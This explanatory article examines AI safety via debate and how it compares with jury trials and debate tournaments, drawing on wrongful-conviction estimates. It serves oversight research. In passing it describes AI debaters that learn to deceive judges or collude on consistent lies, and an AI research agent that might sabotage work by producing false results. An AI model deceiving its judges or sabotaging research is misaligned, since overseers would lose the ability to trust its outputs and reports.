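# Courtroom and debate-tournament comparisons in AI safety via debate

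## What is AI debate, and which human contests is it compared with?

AI safety via debate (AI debate) is a proposed way of training AI systems. Two systems argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. AI debate resembles adversarial trials and competitive debate, which are both much older. In an adversarial trial, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral jury, or a judge sitting without one, decides the disputed facts. In competitive debate, teams argue at organised tournaments and judges decide who wins each round. Proponents of AI debate have drawn on both comparisons, and critics have answered that courts convict innocent people and that tournaments reward tactics. How much either criticism matters depends on how AI debate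 works and what the comparison is meant to show.

### Why anyone wants it

Developers already train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI blog post that introduced the proposal, gave two examples of agents whose work people may struggle to judge, one working in computer security and the other coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise says that even an expert would struggle to judge an autonomous AI agent's full output directly. Scalable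 oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that know or can do more than their supervisors.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so someone has to point it out. If the alleged flaw is bogus, someone has to point that out too. Debate extends this process by having two capable systems attack each other's claims until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

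### The game, step by step

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. In the paper's example, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so anything that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs formally. If V = 1 means that the first debater wins, that debater's expected payoff is P(V = 1) and the opponent's is 1 − P(V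 = 1).

In this exchange, the judge first favours Bali because it is warmer, then Alaska because of the passport problem, then Bali again because of the expedited service. A judge who ended the debate as soon as they felt sure would end it too early. In the paper's version, the debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. A debater also loses by changing the subject. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no…Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

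After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. The verdicts in AI debate are mainly meant to shape these later answers. This is an important difference from a trial, where the argument exists to settle the case at hand.

### The central claim

The proposal rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who must lie to defend an answer is likely to lose to a competent opponent, and training debaters to win should steer them away from such answers. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They present the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and not in others.

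*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) restated the assumption as truth being easier to tell than lies. This is looser than the original claim, because debate depends on lies being easy to expose, and a lie that is easy to tell can also be easy to expose. The paper also raised two lasting questions about the proposal: whether the assumption holds outside domains of easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

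The first experimental evidence came from a simple version of the game, played on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few bright pixels. Two AI debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the liar name the false digit in advance. When the liar could change its claim during the game, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

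The result supports the central claim, and the liars were capable opponents, since both debaters could use the judge itself to search for moves. But the debaters revealed pixels, which cannot be false in the way sentences can, and there was no human judge to flatter or confuse.

### Why one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

A complete case for Alaska or Bali would be a tree too large for anyone to read, with every statement branching into all the possible replies and every reply into all the possible counter-replies. In a debate, the debaters choose a single path through this tree. Suppose Alice's answer is right and she has a good response to every objection. Bob can attack any branch, so he picks the one where he thinks she is weakest. If he loses even there, the judge has some reason to think he would have lost on the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game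 Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still watch one game and see who won. The judge's inference depends heavily on Bob's skill. If he misses the fatal objection, his loss on the path he chose is poor evidence about the branch he overlooked.

Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2 to the power 20, which is a little over a million. The judge cannot check a million numbers, so Alice must also say how many of the primes fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They repeat the process on the half Bob chose, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has only had to add, subtract and test that number for primality. Bob has no way to win if Alice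 told the truth at the start.

Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice wins on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H decides for her. A judge who answers alone can handle the class of problems known as P. A judge who checks a solution offered by one adviser reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal play and a number of rounds that may grow polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

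The theorem assumes flawless players, and the researchers who introduced it call the complexity results "analogies only". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any account of scalable oversight should put learning at its centre, though it grants that the theorem makes it tempting to conclude that people could supervise models solving such problems. A second difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither debater can locate its flaw. Bob may then know that Alice is wrong without knowing which step is at fault.

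### Self-play, and the comparison with a lone adviser

The debaters learn through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as Go and chess programs have done. A beginner only has to beat another beginner, and its opponent improves at the same pace. Using one model for both sides also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which the game requires because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent cannot refute. However, self-play may not produce good play. *AI safety via debate* describes how both debaters could learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, after which one could return to lying and win for a while.

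To test whether the opponent contributes anything, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The adviser gets twice the space per turn, so the judge reads as much argument per round as in a two-sided debate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since half the advisers are trying to mislead. A win for debate over consultancy therefore shows only that debate beats an adviser who is wrong half the time. They also assigned sides in their debates, whereas debaters in the 2018 game pick their own answers.

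The word "debate" has a second meaning in AI research. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes judged debate from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Only judged debate has a counterpart to the jury or the tournament judge.

### A trial and a tournament round

In an adversarial trial, the prosecution argues for guilt, and the defence lawyer argues for the client whatever the lawyer privately believes. Each side chooses which witnesses to call. Ordinary witnesses report what they saw or heard, while expert witnesses may offer opinions on matters outside the jurors' knowledge. OpenAI's blog post likened the two AI debaters to expert witnesses. In cross-examination, each side questions the other side's witnesses in front of the judge or jury.

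Unlike the 2018 debate game, US federal courts screen expert testimony, mainly under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. A judicial committee spent six years revising the rule, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). The amended text, as given by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces in *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, requires the side offering the expert to show the court that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied.

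A trial also has a standard of proof, which sets how sure the fact-finder must be. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury can acquit without believing the defendant innocent. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. In AI debate, the judge picks the better-defended answer, and neither answer starts with a presumption in its favour.

Tournament rounds start from a motion, such as "This House would lower the voting age to 16", the example in a guide from the Oxford Schools competition. Organisers allocate the sides. At the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), each round has four teams of two speakers, two teams for the motion and two against. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams get 15 minutes to prepare and each speaker talks for seven minutes, with short interjections from the other side. Judges rank the teams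 on a ballot, and the teams earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first to last. Other formats look more like AI debate. In the format described in the Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge Handbook*, one affirmative speaker faces one negative speaker, with openings, a three-minute crossfire, rebuttals and closings.

WUDC's manual has judges decide the winner by persuasiveness, within the rules and on the points that each side has to prove. Judges must imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who is open-minded, lacks specialist knowledge and isn't fooled by sophistry. They rely on the material presented unless it plainly contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible, so any other false claim can stand if no opponent attacks it. A motion about the voting age also has no agreed answer against which to check the judges' decision.

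### Three uses of a precedent

People who compare AI debate to courts or tournaments may be making any of three arguments, each of which needs different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes analogies that help people discover ideas from analogies that support a conclusion, and notes that the support can range from bare plausibility to firm prediction.

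The least demanding argument is that people can sometimes judge questions beyond their own knowledge. A few well-documented cases would be enough to show this, if a lay jury worked out which of two opposing experts was right on a question it could not have answered alone. Someone would have to know the right answer independently of the verdict, and the jury would have to have reached it through the arguments rather than through luck or an obvious tell. A high error rate in other cases would not refute this argument, but even a low one would not show that AI debate works.

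Human contests can also suggest design ideas for AI debate. Cross-examination might be worth copying even if trials as a whole perform badly, and a known failure of trials is as useful to a designer as a success. To evaluate a rule such as cross-examination, researchers need to compare the same contest with and without it, then test it in AI debate itself. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments with people as the debaters, suggests that findings that one debate structure is reliably better than another may carry over to advanced AI more readily than findings about how well a single structure performs.

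Forecasting requires much more, because predicting AI debate's accuracy from that of courts takes both a measured accuracy for courts and a reason to think that whatever produces it will also operate in AI debate. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through pipes because the same equations govern both. Nobody has such equations linking juries to AI debate. In a review of Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran calls arguments by analogy much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and forecasting relies on them more heavily than other uses of the comparison do.

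*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the errors of those below it. The paper presents this as an intuition and leaves open which side of the threshold people fall on. If the intuition is right, a modest change in the judges or in the debaters' skill could turn a good record into a bad one, or the reverse. An error rate taken from human courts, whether high or low, would then be a poor guide to the error rate of AI debate.

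## What did proponents claim from courts and tournaments?

The researchers who proposed AI debate wrote only a few sentences about courts and tournaments, and most of those describe how AI debate would differ from both. They did not argue in the early texts that AI debate will work because trials work. The closest argument to that appears in later teaching material for newcomers.

### The 2018 blog post and paper

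In OpenAI's blog post of 3 May 2018, Amodei and Irving suggested that a person may be able to tell which of two AI systems has the better argument even when both understand the problem better than the person does. They compared this to a trial in a single parenthesis, "similar to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury", and cited no research on juries. At the end of the post they warned that people might be poor judges, either because they cannot settle even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe whatever they want to believe.

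A juror who hears two pathologists disagree about a cause of death is in much the same position as the judge in AI debate, since neither can check the claims from their own knowledge. But expert witnesses rarely argue with each other directly. Lawyers call them, question them and decide which parts of their testimony to stress, whereas an AI debater acts as both witness and lawyer. How well juries judge expert testimony may therefore depend a good deal on this division of labour, which AI debate lacks.

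*AI safety via debate* came out the same month and discusses human debates at slightly greater length, under the heading "No one is forced to lie". It first contrasts AI debate with "a legal argument or a typical competitive debate". Lawyers and tournament teams have assigned sides, so someone often has to defend a false position. AI debaters choose what to argue for, so Bob can agree with Alice if she is right. Irving and colleagues liked letting debaters choose because developers would not be explicitly training a system to deceive people, and would not have to define in advance what fooling a person means.

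This difference is narrower than it looks, because the reward still goes to whichever debater the judge picks. Bob is free to tell the truth, but he has a reason to lie whenever he expects a lie to win. Irving and colleagues acknowledged the problem later in the paper, writing that training for maximum convincingness "sounds similar to training for deception". They considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent definition of honesty to apply, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. The protection against lying is therefore an opponent who gains by exposing the lie, as in an adversarial trial.

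"AI safety via debate" also brings back assigned sides in its MNIST experiment, and it recommends them for experiments with people, who might otherwise tell the truth out of habit. The reasoning is sound. If an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play well should become honest. But experiments with assigned sides can't show what letting debaters choose their sides contributes.

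The other stated difference concerns unanswered arguments. Many tournament judges treat a dropped argument, one that the other team did not answer, as conceded. In AI debate, a debater can ignore most of what the opponent has said and still win by exposing a flaw in one argument. Irving and colleagues cited "Debatable", a 2016 episode of the radio programme Radiolab, as their source for the tournament practice. Their reference list contains no study of tournaments or courts.

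AI debate needs this one-flaw rule to stay short. If Bob had to answer every argument, Alice could win by making more arguments than he had time to answer. The drawback is that every one of Alice's claims has to hold.

Irving and colleagues expected that judges might struggle to apply the rule that a debater loses if the opponent shows one of their points to be misleading. Suppose Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a less convincing one, and Alice shows that the less convincing point was misleading. Alice should win, but the judge may still believe Bob's other point. Arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence are even harder to judge by this rule. A prosecution might rely on a motive, a partial fingerprint and a witness who saw the defendant in poor light, and a jury could reasonably convict even after the defence had discredited the witness. Irving and colleagues proposed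 that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can successfully attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A debater who said the witness was probably right could then still win after the opponent pointed out the poor light, but one who said the witness was certainly right could not. They said this proposal would need experiments, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

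After listing these differences, *AI safety via debate* calls existing adversarial debates between humans "a useful analogy". It singles out legal arguments, in which experts explain details to judges or juries who lack their knowledge, and says that knowing "when legal arguments succeed or fail to reach truth" would help in designing AI debate. This is a request for research, and it assumes that legal arguments sometimes fail. Evidence of wrongful convictions does not contradict it and would be part of the information requested.

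The passage appears under the heading "Reasons for optimism", so a reader could fairly take it as mild encouragement. But the paper's main reasons for expecting debate to work are the complexity results, the success of self-play in games such as Go, and the MNIST experiment. If someone showed that juries do no better than chance, those arguments would be mostly unaffected, but the worry about human judges would be much more serious.

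### Askell's talk

Later in 2018, Amanda Askell, a philosopher working on debate at OpenAI, described the proposal at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Askell said that AI debate is "quite dissimilar from a lot of human debates". People in ordinary debates may change their answers and learn from one another as they go, whereas AI systems explore over many training games, and each debate should end up following the line of argument that matters most.

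Her example was a choice between two bicycles. One system recommends a red road bike and the other a blue fixed-gear bike. The first says the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills, and the buyer cares so much about hills that saving $100 on the blue bike would make no difference. If the second system has nothing true to say that would change the buyer's mind, and the first can expose any lie, the second should concede. A tournament team that has to oppose the motion cannot concede without losing the round.

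Asked how developers would collect millions of human judgements without attracting trolls, Askell said they would find or train good judges and work closely with them. She did not mention courts or juries, but this is another departure from trial by jury, where jurors are members of the public who may never have weighed evidence before.

### The 2019 call for social scientists

Irving and Askell developed these ideas in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they argued that the success of AI debate depends partly on how well people judge arguments, and that researchers could study this without waiting for better AI. Language models at the time could not hold the kind of debate Irving and Askell had in mind, so they proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. The method resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person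 plays the part of a machine, except that participants would know people were playing the AI roles.

The paper contains very little about law. Irving and Askell list law and neuroscience as fields adjacent to the social sciences they hoped to recruit from. They also mention law as a subject two expert debaters might argue about, and use medical malpractice as an example of a question that requires knowledge of both medicine and law. The paper does not discuss the fact that American juries decide malpractice cases, and it cites no research on how accurate juries are.

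Lawyers matter to the paper for another reason, which is that they may be good at misleading people. An honest debater's win is informative only if the liar argued well. Irving and Askell worried that most experts would make poor liars because they had been trained only to try to tell the truth. They thought experts in law, politics and philosophy might be exceptions, since they might have learned to construct "intentionally misleading but self consistent narratives". This skill, which a critic of trials might hold against lawyers, would make them useful opponents in an experiment.

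Irving and Askell also list criteria for a good test question, which help to show why they could not have relied on court records instead. Experimenters must know the right answer independently of the debate. The wrong answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check some facts. (Two debaters who have seen a coin land cannot usefully argue about it in front of a judge who never sees it.) The judge should also be unable to spot a liar from tone of voice, eye contact or hesitation.

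Trials often meet the requirements for plausible wrong answers and better-informed speakers. They usually fail the requirement that someone knows the right answer, because courts hold trials largely to find out what happened. Jurors also watch the witnesses, so they may reach the right verdict by noticing a nervous manner that an AI system would not have. Tournament motions are even less suitable, since many have no agreed answer.

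The paper reports some informal debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one, the debaters argued over whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never found out what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer could solve a standard logic problem, and the liar claimed to have a fast algorithm for it. After a long exchange, the honest debater narrowed the claim down to a step where the probabilities no longer added up to one. The judge and several people who read the transcript all identified the honest debater.

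The lesson Irving and Askell drew from these two debates was that the structure of a debate matters a great deal. They did not treat the debates as data, and two could not have settled much anyway. The 2018 paper had expressed hope of learning the same kind of lesson from legal arguments.

The word "jury" does appear in the paper, but in the name of a theorem. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns majority votes. Suppose an odd number n of judges each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

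P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Irving and Askell cited the theorem to show that voting can strengthen slightly good judgement and make slightly bad judgement worse. They added that combining judgements may be more complicated when those judgements are matters of probability.

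The theorem is not evidence about real juries, because it takes each juror's accuracy as given. It also assumes that jurors judge independently, which is a strong assumption for AI debate. Judges who read the same transcript may all fall for the same misleading argument, and adding more judges would then help much less than the formula suggests.

Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" for AI debate, following a precedent from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, that they stayed accurate for years, and that brief training improved forecasters' accuracy. Irving and Askell pointed out that designers of AI debate can train their judges and drop those who perform badly, whereas most social scientists want to learn how people behave without intervention. A finding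 about untrained jurors would therefore show only how judges might perform before such training and selection.

Irving and Askell's central assumption is that results from debates between people will carry over to debates between AI systems. They called this "a hard ask", but expected some of what they learned about judges to remain useful even if the AI methods changed, because the judges would still be human. They worried most about an experiment making an unsafe method look safe, for instance because the human liars were reluctant or out of practice.

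### An objection to the judicial model

One social scientist who responded to the 2019 paper complained that it offered a "judicial model" of AI ethics, in which a system that learns to win over a judge learns to predict verdicts. Machine learning systems can already predict the outcomes of some lawsuits, and nobody regards them as progress towards ethical AI. A self-driving car could likewise learn to crash in whichever way costs its owner least in court. Its choices might match local morality where the law does, but only as a side effect. The critic added that values vary between cultures, and that averaging people's judgements might represent none of them well.

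The objection is strongest for moral and political questions, where researchers have no independent answers to check against and may be unable to tell good judgement from successful prediction of the judge. It is weaker for factual questions, such as a physics problem with a known solution, because researchers can check whether the judge chose the true answer. Irving and Askell wanted to begin with such questions for that reason. They also accepted that no learned model of human values would apply everywhere. But they hoped to move on to questions about values, and their paper gives no method for confirming that a winning moral argument is correct.

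### Juries in teaching material

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI, relies more heavily on the jury comparison than the original proponents did. Its explanation of AI debate first uses juries to illustrate the assumption that people can evaluate debates on subjects in which they aren't experts. Jurors know little about law or forensics, it says, but "we still trust them" to reach a conclusion about guilt. It later cites juries judging barristers, and voters judging politicians, as "real-world evidence" that non-experts can pick a winner in debates on complex subjects.

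Neither example is enough to support AI debate. People may trust juries for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a belief that citizens should share in the power to punish. Anyone can pick a winner, even at random. AI debate needs judges who pick the right winner, and a verdict alone does not show whether the jury was right.

The example of politicians causes a further problem, because BlueDot Impact also lists political debates among its reasons for doubt. It warns that they often descend into personal attacks and soundbites, that the true answer isn't always the most persuasive one, and that nobody knows how far non-experts' ability to judge debates will extend as AI systems improve. These cautions are sensible, and they show that BlueDot Impact was not promising success on the basis of juries. Still, it used as evidence what had been, in 2018, a parenthetical remark about what a judge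 "may be able" to do. BlueDot Impact also cites a 2024 experiment that bears on AI debate much more directly than juries do. In that experiment, weaker AI models judged debates between stronger ones and found the true answer 76% of the time, against a baseline of 48%.

### Recent technical papers

Technical papers have mostly focused on a different comparison from 2018, between debate and complexity theory. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) described that analogy as promising and deserving further attention. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarised the original proposal as an argument by analogy to complexity theory, without mentioning the legal comparison.

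Michael and colleagues tested the proposal itself in written debates where the debaters quoted evidence and the judge could ask questions. Obfuscated arguments, which might have kept debate from converging on the truth, were not a significant problem in their setting. They also argued that debate could be useful without perfect accuracy, even if some questions remain unsettled, as long as judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit.

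A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting, would be a good place to look for courts used as proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one. It was written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and Irving was a co-author. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues the training while the agent is in use.

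The sketch makes no appeal to courts or tournaments, and the comparison it reproduces from 2018 is with Go. Buhl and colleagues proposed using test debates to assess human judges. Researchers could compare the judges' decisions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, and at least look for known biases where there is no answer key. Buhl and colleagues warned that good results in mathematics might not carry over to other subjects, and that nobody yet knows how low the error rate would have to be. They expected good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure, and concluded that the overall case "is not strong with current techniques".

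Buhl and colleagues' treatment of errors gives another reason not to apply a court error rate to AI debate. They expected judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they were concerned only with systematic ones, such as a bias that a debater could learn to exploit. Random mistakes don't average out for a defendant, who can go to prison because of a single one. A court error rate would combine random and systematic mistakes, and AI debate could do worse than that rate if its judges' mistakes were all biased in the same direction.

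Buhl and colleagues' sketch suggested letting debaters block certain types of claims that people are likely to judge wrongly. Courts do something similar when they keep unreliable expert testimony from a jury, though the sketch doesn't mention the parallel. In other respects, the newer designs look less like a trial than the 2018 game did. In prover-estimator debate, the method the sketch has in mind, one system breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each, so neither has quite the job of a prosecutor or a defence lawyer.

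### Five claims to test

The proponents' texts and the later work that built on them contain five claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. Lay judges can follow disputes between experts. This is a proof of possibility. OpenAI's blog post hinted at it and BlueDot Impact stated it more firmly. It needs cases in which jurors or other lay judges found an answer that someone could confirm independently.

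2. The failures of legal argument can inform the design of AI debate. This is a design idea, and it comes from the 2018 paper. It needs an explanation of why particular trials went wrong, and a count of wrong verdicts would not be enough.

3. Designers of AI debate can borrow legal rules. This is also a design idea. The 2018 and 2019 papers did not propose any particular rule, but Cullen O'Keefe later looked for some in evidence law. It needs comparisons of AI debate with and without the borrowed rule.

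4. Human debaters can stand in for AI systems. This is a forecast, and the 2019 paper depends on it. It needs evidence that results with human debaters also hold for AI debaters.

5. AI debate differs from trials and tournaments in ways that matter, including free choice of sides and the one-flaw rule. The rules themselves are design choices, but the claim that they will spare AI debate the faults of human contests is a forecast, which only tests of AI debate can confirm.

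## How often do courts convict innocent people, and what does that show about AI debate?

Juries still convict innocent people, some of whom go to death row, even though legal systems have revised their procedures over centuries, each side has a strong reason to expose the other's mistakes, witnesses who lie risk prosecution, and the standard of proof for a criminal conviction is high. AI debate has not had centuries of revision, and its debaters may become more persuasive than any lawyer. Someone could therefore object that if contests between advocates mislead juries despite the safeguards of a trial, they will probably mislead the judges in AI debate too.

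A comment on *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law*, a forum post about borrowing courtroom rules, raised a milder doubt. The commenter asked why anyone should think rules of evidence had developed towards finding the truth, since legal systems have other purposes and the people who change the rules may be wrong about which evidence misleads. This weakens the case for copying courts, but it also weakens the objection, because if courts aren't designed mainly to find the truth, their mistakes are weaker evidence about a procedure that is.

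The objection also depends on how often courts reach the wrong verdict. They rarely find out when they have convicted an innocent person, so researchers have had to estimate the rate indirectly.

### Death sentences

US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. The figure is the number of known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, divided by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. An exoneration is an official decision that a convicted person is no longer legally responsible for the crime. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) called Scalia's claim "silly" in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. Nobody re-examines most convictions, so his method counts every undiscovered mistake as a correct verdict.

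Gross and colleagues studied death sentences instead, because lawyers and courts keep reviewing those cases for years. Almost all death sentences follow a jury trial. From 1973 to 2004, US courts sentenced 7,482 people to death, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. The true share of innocent people is likely to be higher, because many prisoners had been sentenced recently and exonerations took about ten years on average. Courts and officials had also moved 2,675 prisoners off death row into ordinary imprisonment, after which lawyers and courts mostly stop looking for errors. Gross and colleagues found that prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who did.

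To correct for this, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how many patients will die of a disease when some leave the study early. Here exoneration takes the place of death, and prisoners leave the study when they die, when they receive a lesser sentence, or when the study period ends. The share exonerated by time t is

1 − ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product runs over each time up to t at which someone won exoneration, dᵢ is the number who won it then, and nᵢ is the number still under threat of execution just before. The result estimates how many would have won exoneration if everyone had stayed on death row. After 21.4 years it was 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

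This calculation assumes that the prisoners who leave death row are as likely to win exoneration, had they stayed, as those who remain. Gross and colleagues doubted it. Executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent, because lawyers and courts look hardest at a case as the execution date approaches. Resentenced prisoners are probably more likely to be innocent, because officials often reduce a death sentence when they have doubts about guilt. If nobody who left by execution or resentencing could have won exoneration, the estimate would be only 2.2%. But 48.3% of prisoners leave by resentencing. If they would have won exoneration at 1.77 times the average rate, and executed prisoners never would have, the estimate returns to

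2.2% + (1.77 × 2.2% × 48.3%) = 4.1%.

Gross and colleagues thought that twice the average rate was reasonable, and so regarded 4.1% as conservative.

Exoneration is an imperfect sign of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. But the method also treats as guilty all 216 prisoners who had spent more than 21.4 years on death row without being exonerated.

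Gross and colleagues warned against applying their figure to other crimes. Police and prosecutors may pursue weaker cases when someone has died, which would make murder convictions less reliable than most, but no data confirm this. The rate may also vary within capital murder, since jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment over death. The study covers only convictions, so it can't show how often juries acquit guilty people or how often their verdicts are right overall.

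### Comparing juries with trial judges

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), studied acquittals as well as convictions. They asked the judges in more than 3,500 trials from the 1950s how they would have decided the cases without a jury. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), repeated part of the study with more than 300 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington DC and Maricopa County, Arizona. They used a questionnaire to ask the judges for their own verdicts before the juries returned.

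The results barely changed in half a century. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) calculated these figures from both studies, excluding trials with hung juries.

| | 1950s trials | 2000–01 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both would acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquits, trial judge would convict | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicts, trial judge would acquit | 2.3% | 5.5% |

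Trial judges and juries agreed in about 80% of the earlier cases and 77% of the later ones. But both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts in individual cases were unrelated.

A trial judge and a jury can believe the same account of a crime and still reach different verdicts, so disagreement doesn't always mean that one of them got the facts wrong. Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries felt free to follow their own values in close cases. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) later re-examined this idea. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements. Their data suggested that judges needed less proof to convict than juries did, although judges were more willing to acquit when they thought the prosecution's evidence was weak. The judges were also answering a hypothetical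 question, while the jury's verdict decided what happened to the defendant.

Agreement can still put a rough ceiling on accuracy, as Spencer showed. Suppose that the trial judge and the jury are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

With 77% agreement, p is about 87%, and with 80% agreement, it is about 89%. The equation also has a much lower solution, because two fact-finders who were usually wrong would agree just as often. Spencer took the higher solution, so any error from this choice would overstate the jury's accuracy.

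The assumption of independence probably makes juries look more accurate than they are, too. The judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a liar who convinces both raises their agreement while lowering their accuracy. Spencer therefore estimated that juries were right in no more than 87% of the later cases. The figure applies whether "right" means that the verdict matched what really happened or only that the jury correctly applied the standard of proof to the evidence it heard. AI debate needs judges whose verdicts match the truth, because rejecting a true answer for lack of proof is still a mistake in training.

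Spencer also estimated the two kinds of error separately, using ratings of how strong the evidence was and stronger statistical assumptions. By these estimates, juries in the later study convicted about 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted about 14% of guilty ones, and about 10% of their convictions were wrong. The standard errors were 7, 3 and 3 percentage points. The trials were not a random sample, and Spencer cautioned against generalising even to other trials in the same four places. If the 25% figure is anywhere near correct, it damages the courtroom comparison more than the 4.1% figure for death sentences does.

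### Known exonerations

The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, collects known exonerations since 1989. It had recorded 3,646 by the end of 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It found 97 exonerations in 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to figures from the following year's report reproduced on the Charles Smith Blog (2026), which covers forensic science and wrongful convictions.

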